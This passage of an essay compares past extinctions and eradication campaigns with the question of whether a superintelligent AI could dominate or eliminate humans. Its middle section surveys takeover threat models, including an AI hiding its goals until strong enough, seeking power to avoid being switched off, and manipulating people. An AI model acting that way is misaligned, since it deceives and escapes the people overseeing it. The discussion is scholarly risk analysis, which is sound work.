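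The gap between human and wild predators' kill rates was largest at sea. Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators* reports that the survey covered 399 species and that fishing removes on average about 14% of the total weight of adult fish each year. Hakai Magazine's *Humans Kill 14 Times More Adult Fish Than Wild Predators* reports that people take adult fish at 14 times the rate of wild predators, which implies that wild predators take about 1%. On land, it reports that people killed large carnivores at 9.2 times the rate of wild predators and medium-sized carnivores at 4.3 times.

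Killing adults matters because they produce the next generation. Most young fish die early whatever people do, but a large adult may keep spawning for years. Mongabay's *Humans are super predators* (2015) quotes Nicholas Dulvy of Simon Fraser University, who considers the comparison a useful sign of how badly many hunting and fishing policies fit the prey's ecology.

A fish population can survive a high kill rate if enough young fish replace the adults. The survey compared kill rates and did not count how many populations died out. It also covered contemporary hunting and fishing, so it could not include species that people had already exterminated.

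### Prey with no experience of the predator

Naive prey are animals with no evolved or learned response to a new kind of predator. Most examples come from islands. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and had eliminated most of the native forest birds by the 1980s. The birds had evolved without any such predator, and the snake raided their nests at night. It was also a subsidised predator, since it ate introduced lizards as well as birds. Steller's sea cow, a slow marine mammal of the North Pacific, died out 27 years after Europeans first described it in 1741.

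Island animals are less wary than mainland ones. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared how close a person could get to lizards of 66 species before they fled. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and lizards on more remote islands let them come closer still.

But some prey learn quickly. In *Recolonizing Carnivores and Naive Prey*, Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) studied moose in places where bears and wolves were returning after an absence of 50 to 130 years. In Scandinavia, brown bears killed adult moose at unusually high rates where the moose had no experience of bears. Around Yellowstone, moose mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls. The moose adjusted within one generation, and Berger and colleagues concluded that people need not fear that returning carnivores would wipe out local prey.

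Moose are a favourable case because their ancestors lived with wolves and bears for a very long time and may have passed on some capacity to respond to them. Animals also have to survive an encounter with a predator to learn from it. A moose that loses a calf can be more careful with the next one, but a bird can't learn from a snake that kills it on the nest.

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two thirds of the world's genera of large mammals died out, including mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos. This may be the largest example of humans wiping out naive prey, but it is also the most disputed. Losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, which humans reached late, and lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans. Many of the lost animals had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Both facts suggest that people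 were responsible.

*A Multispecies Overkill Simulation of the End-Pleistocene Megafaunal Mass Extinction* (Alroy, 2001) modelled people spreading through North America, assuming that their numbers grew slowly and that they hunted at random with little effort. The simulation still correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 prey species survived. Because large animals breed slowly, even light hunting can wipe them out. This matters for the naive prey argument, because animals that learn to run away may still die out if hunters keep catching a few every year.

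The opposing case rests on climate and on the scarcity of sites where people clearly killed these animals, especially in Australia. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) compared dated remains with records of temperature and human numbers, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*. Many researchers now accept that people played a large part and argue about how much the climate added. The dates are too imprecise to show whether most species vanished soon after meeting people or dwindled over thousands of years, so the Ice Age extinctions are weak evidence about how fast naive prey disappear.

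### Diseases that reached most of a species

In recent decades, disease has probably affected more wild vertebrate species than any hunter has. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele and colleagues (2019) attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease. Of these species, 90 are presumed extinct and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

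Lambert and colleagues (2020), also writing in *Science*, called the data and methods deficient. They accepted that the disease was serious, but argued that nobody knew how many species it had affected and that other causes of decline needed more attention. Scheele and colleagues replied that Lambert's group had considered too little of the evidence, and stood by the figure of 501 species. Many of the declines happened before biologists identified the fungus in the 1990s, so some of the evidence has to be retrospective. That makes the total less certain than the severity of the disease in the populations that biologists watched collapse.

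The fungus infects many species, some of which tolerate it, and this is one of the conditions McCallum and colleagues list for a disease to cause extinction. Even so, more than 80% of the species in the count survived. The fungus did the most harm to large frogs with small ranges in wet climates, which again suggests that a wide range offers some protection.

Two species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island had no such protection. Black rats arrived by ship in about 1899, and within roughly a decade both native species were extinct. Wyatt and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean) Correlates with Introduced Infectious Disease*, looked for a blood parasite that fleas carry between rats. They found it in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but in none collected before. The samples were few, and the black rats may also have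 competed with the native rats, but this remains one of the best-supported cases of a disease destroying a whole mammal species. The black rats survived and kept the parasite in circulation.

### Species that people tried to eliminate

Most of the extinctions so far were side effects. Deliberate campaigns show what happens when a more intelligent species wants another one gone.

Smallpox is the best-known case of deliberate eradication. The virus infected only humans, and its rash made cases easy to recognise. Health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it until the virus had nobody left to infect. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Vets did the same with rinderpest, a deadly disease of cattle and their relatives, which caused its last known outbreak in 2001. Both viruses had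 once spread over several continents, but each needed an unbroken chain of infections, and vaccinators could break the chain without finding every virus. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep smallpox virus.

Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, shows how an alternative host can make a species harder to eradicate. An estimated 3.5 million people had it in 1986, and by 2024 the annual number of human cases had fallen to 15. But health workers in Chad discovered in 2012 that the worm also infects dogs, and the eradication campaign is still not over.

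The mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which carries yellow fever and dengue, survived a joint effort by the countries of the Americas to eliminate it. The effort began in 1947, and by the early 1960s, 18 mainland countries had declared themselves free of the mosquito. But the United States and several others had not finished eliminating it, governments lost interest, and it spread back over most of its old range.

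Rats on continents have been equally hard to eliminate. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and people began cutting off tails and releasing the rats to breed. In Baltimore in the 1940s, researchers killed most of the rats on some city blocks, and the populations grew back. Alberta in Canada has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s, but only by patrolling its border permanently.

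Conservationists have removed rats from islands hundreds of times, including from South Georgia in the South Atlantic. To succeed, they must kill animals faster than the population replaces them, even when few are left, put every individual at risk, and stop others from arriving. These conditions are easier to meet on an island. The rats of Baltimore were no cleverer than those of South Georgia, but rats from nearby areas could move in to replace those that were killed.

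### What it costs to find the last ones

On Santiago Island in the Galápagos, each of the last goats cost far more to remove than the earlier ones. Sailors and settlers had brought goats to the islands, where the animals stripped the vegetation that giant tortoises eat. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz et al., 2009) describes how hunters removed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years, for about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats accounted for $2.0 million of that. This works out to about $2,000 for each of them, compared with about $50 for each of the earlier goats. The team then spent another $467,000 checking that none remained.

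A simple model shows why removing each animal takes more effort as a population shrinks. If the time needed to find an animal is inversely proportional to the number left, each halving of the population takes the same amount of searching. Reducing a million animals to 1,000 therefore takes about as much searching as reducing 1,000 to one, because each requires about ten halvings.

On the island of Pinta, also in the Galápagos, hunters killed over 41,000 goats between 1971 and 1982. In the following decade the authorities twice wrongly declared the island free of goats. Hunters removed the last ones in a new campaign between 1999 and 2003.

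Both campaigns depended on what hunters call Judas goats. Goats are sociable, so a goat wearing a radio collar will look for others and lead hunters to them. Hunters then have to do much less searching, but the method would be less useful against a solitary species.

The rising cost of hunting a species' last survivors deters only hunters who want a profit, and it does not always deter them. Collectors paid more for the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, as it became rare. In 1844 men killed the last known breeding pair, on an islet off Iceland, to sell to a dealer.

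### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. People drove it out of North America without finding every fly. They bred males, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. According to CBS News' *What to know about the flesh-eating New World screwworm fly*, a female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring.

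This method becomes more effective as the target becomes rarer. Suppose that an area contains a million wild males and aircraft release nine million sterile ones in each generation. Only one mating in ten is then fertile. If the flies would otherwise multiply fivefold, their numbers halve. The same release now outnumbers the wild males by 18 to one, and their numbers over successive generations are

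1,000,000 → 500,000 → 132,000 → 9,500 → 50 → 0.

The calculation assumes that sterile males compete as well as wild ones for mates and that no flies arrive from outside. In practice, the work took far longer. The United States considered the fly eradicated in 1966, but *Flesh-eating screwworm reappears in US* (McCormick Sanchez, 2026) describes an outbreak in 1972 with 90,000 reported cases. The United States and Mexico released more than 94 billion sterile flies between 1962 and 1975, according to FOX 4's *U.S. plans to drop millions of flies over Texas and Mexico* (2025). The campaign then pushed the screwworm south through Central America, and regular releases in Panama kept it from returning. The species was never close to extinction, because it survived in South America and on some Caribbean islands.

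The barrier failed in 2023. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has identified several contributing causes, including illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). By June 2026 the fly had reached Texas. Gibbs's *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (2026) reports 116 infested animals in the United States as of 6 November, and KEDT reported 191 by 29 November. Officials confirmed 104 of these 191 cases in November, compared with 36 in October.

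Releasing sterile flies still works, but the countries that used the technique had let their capacity shrink. Edward Burgess, an entomologist quoted in ETV Bharat's *What To Know About The New World Screwworm Fly And Its Reappearance* (2026), says that programmes to breed and release the flies had largely shut down outside Panama. McCormick Sanchez reports that the one remaining plant was making 100 million flies a week in June 2026, whereas officials estimated that they would need 500 million to push the screwworm back to the jungle between Panama and Colombia. A new $750 million plant in Texas should produce up to 300 million a week from autumn 2027, according to KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026), which leaves the screwworm time to spread before then.

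### Cases missing from the record

Writers choose the passenger pigeon and the locust as examples because their extinction was surprising. These cases show that billions or trillions of animals can disappear, but not how often this happens. To find that out, someone would have to list every abundant and widespread species that came under similar pressure and count how many survived, which nobody has done. The list would include the coyote, which has spread over most of North America despite more than a century of government trapping and poisoning.

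The record also omits most extinctions. Insects, snails and frogs can die out before any biologist has described them, and those with small ranges are the most likely to go unnoticed. Counting them would probably strengthen the evidence that species with small ranges are more likely to die out, and make very common species a smaller share of all extinctions.

Near-extinctions are also easy to overlook, because species that recover don't appear in lists of extinctions. The black robin of the Chatham Islands, near New Zealand, fell to five birds. *Genomic trajectories of a near-extinction event in the Chatham Island black robin* reports that only one pair produced viable young between 1979 and 1981, and that every robin alive today comes from the population that went through this bottleneck. Thousands of generations on small islands may have rid the species of some harmful genes before the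 decline. *Genomic signatures of near-extinction and rebirth of the crested ibis* traces the bird's recovering populations to the last wild pair, which biologists identified in 1981.

These recoveries show that a species can sometimes come back from a few individuals, well below the usual thresholds for a viable population. But conservationists protected both birds and helped them breed, so these cases are weak evidence about whether such small groups could recover while something was still hunting them. Other species may have declined to a single pair on unvisited islands and died out without anyone knowing.

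## Whether AI would stand to humans as humans stand to other species

People saved the black robin from extinction and eradicated the goats of Santiago Island, and the animals had no influence on either decision. Many people who worry about AI fear that a superintelligence could put humans in the same position.

### The argument from dominance

The argument has four steps:

1. Humans control what happens to most other large animals. When people want the land that animals live on, people usually get it.
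2. They have this control because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster.
3. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans.
4. Human survival would then depend on what those systems chose to do.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several versions of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the gorilla problem, asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees have never switched humanity off, and answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep control. If those AIs did not want to obey, humans could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Joe Carlsmith, who also writes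 on AI risk, likes the comparison as an intuition but says its logic is far from airtight.

Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that computer chips operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would have more than 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. This illustration doesn't predict how fast an AI would think, because the speed of a component is a poor guide to the speed of a whole mind.

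The claim that humans control other species because of their intelligence relies on a single example, which makes it harder to support. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. "Intelligence" also covers many abilities, and exceeding humans at one of them, as calculators do at arithmetic, does not by itself give control. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they had farms or guns, so perhaps humans owe their position more to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on, than to individual brains.

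If culture is what gave humans control over other species, AIs could have that advantage too. AI systems can learn from human writing, and copies of a system can share what they learn far faster than people can teach one another.

Even if every step is sound, the argument establishes only that humans would depend on AI, which does not imply extinction. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now because people chose to protect them. An argument for human extinction must also show that an AI would make choices that nobody could survive.

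### Two readings of "no natural predators"

Few animals regularly hunt people, and none limits human numbers. This puts humans at the top of the food chain, but only in relation to the animals around them, so it doesn't show that they would be safe from a new opponent. Being at the top did not protect wolves, lions and bears from people. As adults, they had little to fear from other animals, but people now kill large carnivores far faster than wild predators do.

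On the other reading, humans are naive prey that have never had to defend themselves against anything more capable. This is more accurate, but unlike the birds of Guam, people can learn about a danger from others' accounts and prepare for it before it appears, and they were arguing about superintelligence long before anyone could build it.

Preparation is harder if the AI hides its goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would have good reason to hide them while it was weaker than humans, and to behave well until it could achieve them. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, and people might have little to learn from before it was too late.

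### Practice against human enemies

Humans have always faced intelligent opponents in one another. They have developed locks, passwords, audits, treaties, courts and armies, and some of these work even against people cleverer than those who use them. An auditor can catch a cleverer fraudster by demanding records and comparing them with the bank's. Hendrycks describes how members of a group can band together against anyone who tries to exploit them, and thinks AI systems might restrain one another in a similar way.

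This experience comes from dealing with opponents of roughly equal ability, who sleep, age and cannot copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. When one side has been much more powerful, the weaker side has generally fared badly.

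The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports both sides of the argument. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. A small force can defeat a large population by exploiting its divisions, and an AI might likewise recruit some people against others. But the conquerors wanted living subjects to work for them, and more than a million people still speak the language of the Aztecs.

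The history of war is good evidence that people can resist opponents about as capable as themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could resist one that has no use for the people it defeats.

### Predator or invasive species

Bengio and colleagues think AI is better compared to an invasive species than to a predator. A predator needs its prey, they argue, and so cannot hunt it to extinction. An invasive species may need nothing from the native species it displaces, and can leave that species with a diminished role or none. They make this comparison because developers are explicitly designing AI to do what people do.

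Their contrast leaves out subsidised predators such as the brown tree snake, which was also an invader. Their comparison is useful for the idea that AI might take over the human niche, the role and resources on which humans live.

A person's "niche" can mean either their job or the resources they need to stay alive. Developers are building AI to do people's jobs, but a subsistence farmer who sells no labour would lose her niche only if the AI's owners, or the AI itself, took her land or water. Most people in cities live by selling their labour, so they could be in danger sooner, unless their governments or the AIs provided for them. The comparison with an invading species therefore explains how people could lose income and influence better than it explains how humans would die out.

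The record of invasions also suggests that competitors are less deadly than predators. Using a study of island birds, Freitas-Groff estimates in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that each introduced mammal that preys on birds raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each introduced plant-eater does not raise it. Plant-eating mammals compete directly with few birds, so this is only a rough test. An AI economy that kept growing could also take far more resources from people than introduced plant-eaters take from birds.

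### The case for mutualism

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in *Noema* in 2023, reject the comparison between AI and a dominant species. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and they do not rule out that it could kill everyone. But they consider this extremely unlikely and think preventing it should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

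Richards and colleagues argue that intelligence does not decide which species die out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably contributed to a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The fungus that has killed so many frogs also supports this point, since it has no brain. They also object to the picture of species competing for a place at the top. They describe a web of species that depend on one another, in which natural selection often favours mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

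They argue that when one species does eliminate another, it competes for resources, hunts or over-consumes the other species, or alters the climate or habitat it needs. None of these, they say, applied to AI in 2023. AI did not compete with people for resources, because people supplied its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It could not physically hunt anyone. It could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build AI-controlled weapons, and people could stop them. AI produced a tiny share of carbon emissions, and people decided how many data centres to build.

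Richards and colleagues conclude that AI needs people as people need the plants that produce oxygen. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, so they think mutualism is far more likely than conflict.

They concede that full automation could change this. If machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, cables and all the logistics, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They think full automation is a long way off, because robots are improving much more slowly than software. They also describe each major step towards it as a natural checkpoint, at which people could see the danger and intervene. An AI might try to manipulate people into doing the work for it, so they propose teaching people to recognise manipulation and building tools against it, as companies already do against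 phishing emails.

### How much rests on dependence

Richards and colleagues are right that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent, but intelligence may still add to the danger. For nearly all of the Earth's history, no species could plan. Humans have been able to plan in detail for at least the past 50,000 years, and in that time they have helped to eliminate many other species.

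Their list of ways to cause extinction is also incomplete because it omits disease, which probably killed the native rats of Christmas Island. A more serious problem is that their answers all assume AI depends on people for physical work. They say AI does not compete for resources because people supply them, cannot hunt because it lacks machines to act for it, and cannot transform the environment because people build the data centres. If machines could do all this work, all of these answers would fail.

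Dependence might even push an AI towards conflict. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would want to avoid being switched off. The people who supply its electricity can switch it off, so it would have a reason to find a supply they did not control. In the meantime, it could influence leaders or pay people to work for it. Hendrycks also expects cooperation to last only while humans have something to offer. He observes that people often help one another but rarely help ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return.

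The checkpoints are a better defence, because an AI could not automate the world's mines and factories unnoticed. But people must also be willing to stop the automation. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI, since those that refuse will lose to competitors that do not. Each step could make commercial sense without anyone choosing to make humans unnecessary. Richards and colleagues do not explain how people would overcome this pressure. Nor do they show that their remedy for manipulation would be enough, since training that helps against human scammers might fail against a much more persuasive system.

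Their argument still has force while the dependence lasts, and estimates of when it might end range from soon to never. Automation would remove one of an AI's reasons to keep people alive, but it would not give the AI a reason to kill anyone. The outcome would then depend on the AI's other goals and what it would have to give up to leave people alone.

### What happens to useful animals

Mutualism in nature also tends to depend on need. Beans and clover feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, but they form fewer of the nodules that house the bacteria when the soil already contains plenty of it. The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is only partly reassuring. People could not live without plants, yet they have cleared vast forests and driven many plant species to extinction, because they need plants in general and not each particular kind.

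Domesticated animals may be a closer comparison, since a more intelligent species keeps them for what they provide. Cattle are numerous because they are useful to people. About 1.5 billion are alive today, while the wild ox they descend from died out in 1627. But people decide where cattle live, which of them breed and when they die. Hendrycks remarks that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. If AIs domesticated humans, we would avoid extinction but still be disempowered.

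Horses show what can happen to a species when humans no longer need its work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Cars and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 only about three million remained. Their numbers fell because farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, not because anyone set out to eliminate them. Most of those that remained were kept for pleasure riding. Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so losing their jobs need not have the same effect on their numbers.

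Humans can also be compared to breeders. Dogs became tame because people kept the animals that behaved well, and AI developers likewise keep the systems that serve their users and discard the others, whereas nobody selected invasive species for good behaviour. But breeders can select only for what they notice. According to Hendrycks, a system can spread because it merely appears useful, or because its owners find it inconvenient to switch off. Dog breeders were also more intelligent than their dogs, an advantage that developers would not have over a superior AI.

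### Whether AI would want to dominate

Another objection is that AI has no evolved drive to dominate. Humans compete for status because their ancestors gained food and mates that way, and a machine has no such ancestors. Richards and colleagues suspect that people who see evolution as a battle for supremacy are generalising from the history of primates. An AI could in principle be extremely capable and have no interest in power.

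Bengio and colleagues reply that an AI might seek survival and control of its surroundings because they would help it achieve almost any goal, even if it did not want power for its own sake. This reply assumes that the AI pursues goals in the world, and they propose avoiding the problem by building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. If that worked, the dominance argument would fail for those systems, however intelligent they were.

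Hendrycks offers a different reply, based on natural selection. Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions. He argues that the systems best at spreading would tend to be selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, because their genes become more common.

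Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is very broad. He counts an AI that takes someone's job as often selfish, a standard that would also apply to a combine harvester. It is much easier to show that selection favours AIs that are selfish in this sense than that it favours AIs that would let everyone die. Selection also depends on the environment. People still choose which systems to copy, and Hendrycks thinks that regulation, better training and cooperation could weaken the pressures he describes.

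Neither the objection nor either reply settles the matter. People have no evolved drive to exterminate frogs or locusts, yet they have probably helped to wipe out species of both by accident. An AI could similarly endanger humans without wanting dominance if it had enough power to change the world on a large scale and too little concern for the people living there.

### Turning the comparison into probabilities

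Freitas-Groff tried to measure how much comparisons like these support the fear of extinction. He used reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one to be forecast. A forecaster starts with how often those events led to a given outcome, then adjusts for what makes the new case different. The table gives his average estimates of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, depending on which past events it resembles.

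| Advanced AI resembles | Chance of extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|
| A newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% |
| An earlier technology that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| A product that may have a serious defect | 2.3% |
| A present AI system | 0.07% |
| Another alleged extinction threat, such as an asteroid | 0.005% |

The figure for species is 6.7% in his summary and 8.2% in his detailed calculation. He considers species the most informative class, followed by other extinction threats, and puts little trust in the rest. Combining them all, he gets an average chance of extinction by 2070 between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he weighs extreme values against moderate ones.

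His estimates for species vary mostly with which cases he includes. About half of the large-animal species he considers died out after humans arrived, so the starting point is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and he knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging over eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

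The other apes probably do not belong in this calculation. If control over other species requires language and technology, as the human case suggests, gorillas are weak evidence about an AI that has both. But without the apes only the human case remains, and one case cannot establish a frequency. Using the share of species that died out is also a problem, because humans are far more numerous and widespread than giant kangaroos were, and far better able to understand what is happening to them. On the other hand, humans' closest relatives fared worse than the average large animal. Neanderthals and every other kind of human disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread, although they were few in number and some interbred with the newcomers.

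The estimate for earlier technologies has a different weakness. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has killed everyone, Freitas-Groff's formula puts the chance for the next one at

1/(2*n* + 2).

The answer depends on how many inventions someone decides to count as threatening. Nine inventions give 5%, and 99 would give 0.5%. The count also could not include a past invention that caused extinction, because nobody would have been left to count it.

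He has no reference class for human conquest. He considered including the disappearance of Indigenous peoples, and cites a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but decided that this mostly reflects absorption into larger societies rather than anything like extinction. That is a good reason to leave conquest out of an estimate of extinction. But conquest would have been useful evidence about loss of control, because a people can survive it and still lose its land, language and government.

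Freitas-Groff estimates loss of control separately, as the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control. He bases this on how much of the world's land humans use, how much of the economy governments and companies control, and how much work machines could automate. His averages are between about 16% and 26%, several times his highest average for extinction. Governments and companies consist of people, so they are an uncertain guide to what AI would do, but the gap between loss of control and extinction is consistent with what happened to gorillas, cattle and conquered peoples.

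These figures are starting points from an exercise he describes as rough. On the Effective Altruism Forum page for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he says his final probabilities are all higher than those in the document, although the work made him think extinction less likely than before.

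## How human populations survived plagues, bottlenecks and isolation

No human population has ever faced a more intelligent species. But people have survived epidemics, conquest and long isolation, and their ancestors may once have come close to dying out. The reasons they survived give some idea of what might save people in a worse disaster.

### A possible crash 900,000 years ago

A bottleneck is a period in which a population is very small. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that human ancestors had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Popular Science's *An ‘ancestral bottleneck’ took out nearly 99 percent of the human population* reports that the crash removed about 98.7% of the earlier population. The 1,280 is an effective population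 size, so the total population was probably several times larger.

Their method, FitCoal, starts from a tally of how many of the sampled genomes carry each genetic variant. A small population affects this tally because its members share recent ancestors. Suppose that *N* breeding individuals each have two copies of a gene. Any two copies have a chance of 1/(2*N*) of descending from the same copy one generation earlier, so they stay separate for *t* generations with probability

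(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*.

A population of 1,280 individuals would have kept about 15% of its older genetic differences after 117,000 years, or about 4,900 generations of 24 years. FitCoal calculates the tallies of genetic differences that different population histories would produce and searches for the history that best fits the observed tallies.

But very different histories can produce nearly the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline and a tally that closely matched the one expected from the severe crash. When they gave this tally to FitCoal, it inferred a sharp crash that was not in the constructed history. Two other programs, which use more of the information in each genome, recovered roughly the right history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe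 Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fitted the real data worse than one without it.

Deng and colleagues also noticed that the original analysis found the crash in the ancestry of African populations but not in that of other populations. The two groups shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should appear in both.

Members of the original team defended their result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) by comparing FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct the milder history. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's figures matched the average of ten billion simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's were off by a factor of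 about 100. The team also reported no significant difference between African and non-African populations. FitCoal recovered the bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, and mushi did not. These tests show that FitCoal can detect a real crash, but the critics' main complaint was that it also reports crashes that never happened.

The archaeological evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a gap in the African fossil record at about the time of the proposed crash. But many sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the same period, as the archaeologist Nick Ashton points out in Smithsonian magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*. Any crash may have affected only one group, perhaps in Africa.

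Other genetic studies suggest declines that were milder or happened at other times. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* assumed a fall in effective population from 100,000 to 10,000 and dated it to about 980,000 years ago. The geneticist Aylwyn Scally, quoted by Cambridge Reproduction, a research network, describes two ancestral populations that separated and later rejoined. One became very small just after the split and took a million years to grow back. Much more recently, according to *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population*, the effective size of the populations ancestral to Europeans and Asians fell to less than a tenth of its peak.

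If the crash to 1,280 did happen, it is good evidence that a few thousand people can persist for a very long time. But living people descend only from groups that survived, so we cannot tell from their DNA how many groups of that size died out.

### Plague and conquest

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague that reached Europe in 1347, killed about a third to 60% of Europeans within roughly five years. The range is wide because hardly anyone recorded deaths systematically, so historians extrapolate from tax rolls, manor accounts and lists of priests. Pollen from lakes and bogs suggests that farming collapsed in some regions but continued almost undisturbed in others, including parts of Poland and Ireland.

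Plague kept returning for more than three centuries because the bacterium also lives in rodents and their fleas. England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century. But no outbreak brought Europeans near extinction, and survivors had years to raise children before the next one.

Indigenous American populations fell much further after 1492. Estimates of the population before contact range from about 8 million to more than 100 million, so the number of deaths is very uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics from Europe killed 90% of Indigenous Americans.

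That estimate overstates the role of disease if it ignores what colonists did. By the 1490s, the Spanish were forcing the Taíno on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola to work in mines and fields. A Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 Taíno, four years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic reached the island. Overwork, hunger and violence, perhaps along with unrecorded diseases, had already killed many of them. Disease played a larger part in central Mexico, where epidemics in 1520, 1545 and 1576 killed enormous numbers of people.

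Violence and displacement also made the epidemics worse. Hungry people are more likely to die of an infection, and colonists moved many survivors into crowded missions where infections spread easily. Among the Jemez people of New Mexico, the main collapse came only after Spanish missions opened in the 1620s, some 80 years after the first Spanish expedition. Historians cannot reliably estimate how many people each cause killed, because the same people often suffered several at once.

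Some peoples did disappear. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, who probably never numbered more than a couple of thousand, lost access to the coast where they fished as European settlers occupied it. They also suffered from disease and attacks, and these pressures did not ease. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died of tuberculosis in 1829.

### Islands that shut out influenza

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the death toll at 17.4 million to 100 million. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* cites an estimate that a third of the world caught the virus, and notes that misdiagnosis and missing records may have made the counts too low.

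Some islands did far worse than average, and others escaped almost entirely. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared each place's death rate with the controls it imposed on ships. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored everyone on board for at least a day before letting them land.

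| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, began quarantining ships for five days on 23 November 1918. Influenza did not arrive until 1920, when officials recorded no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost between 19% and 22% of its people, the worst death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. Western Samoa was also short of food and medical help, so quarantine does not explain the whole difference. New Zealand, which had no systematic border controls, lost a far smaller share of its people than Western Samoa.

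Long sea voyages made quarantine easier because outbreaks on board had often ended before the ship reached port, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. Elsewhere, quarantine often failed because many countries acted after the virus had already arrived or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms, according to *Back to the Future*. The partial quarantines in Fiji and Tahiti had the second weakness because they released passengers who seemed well.

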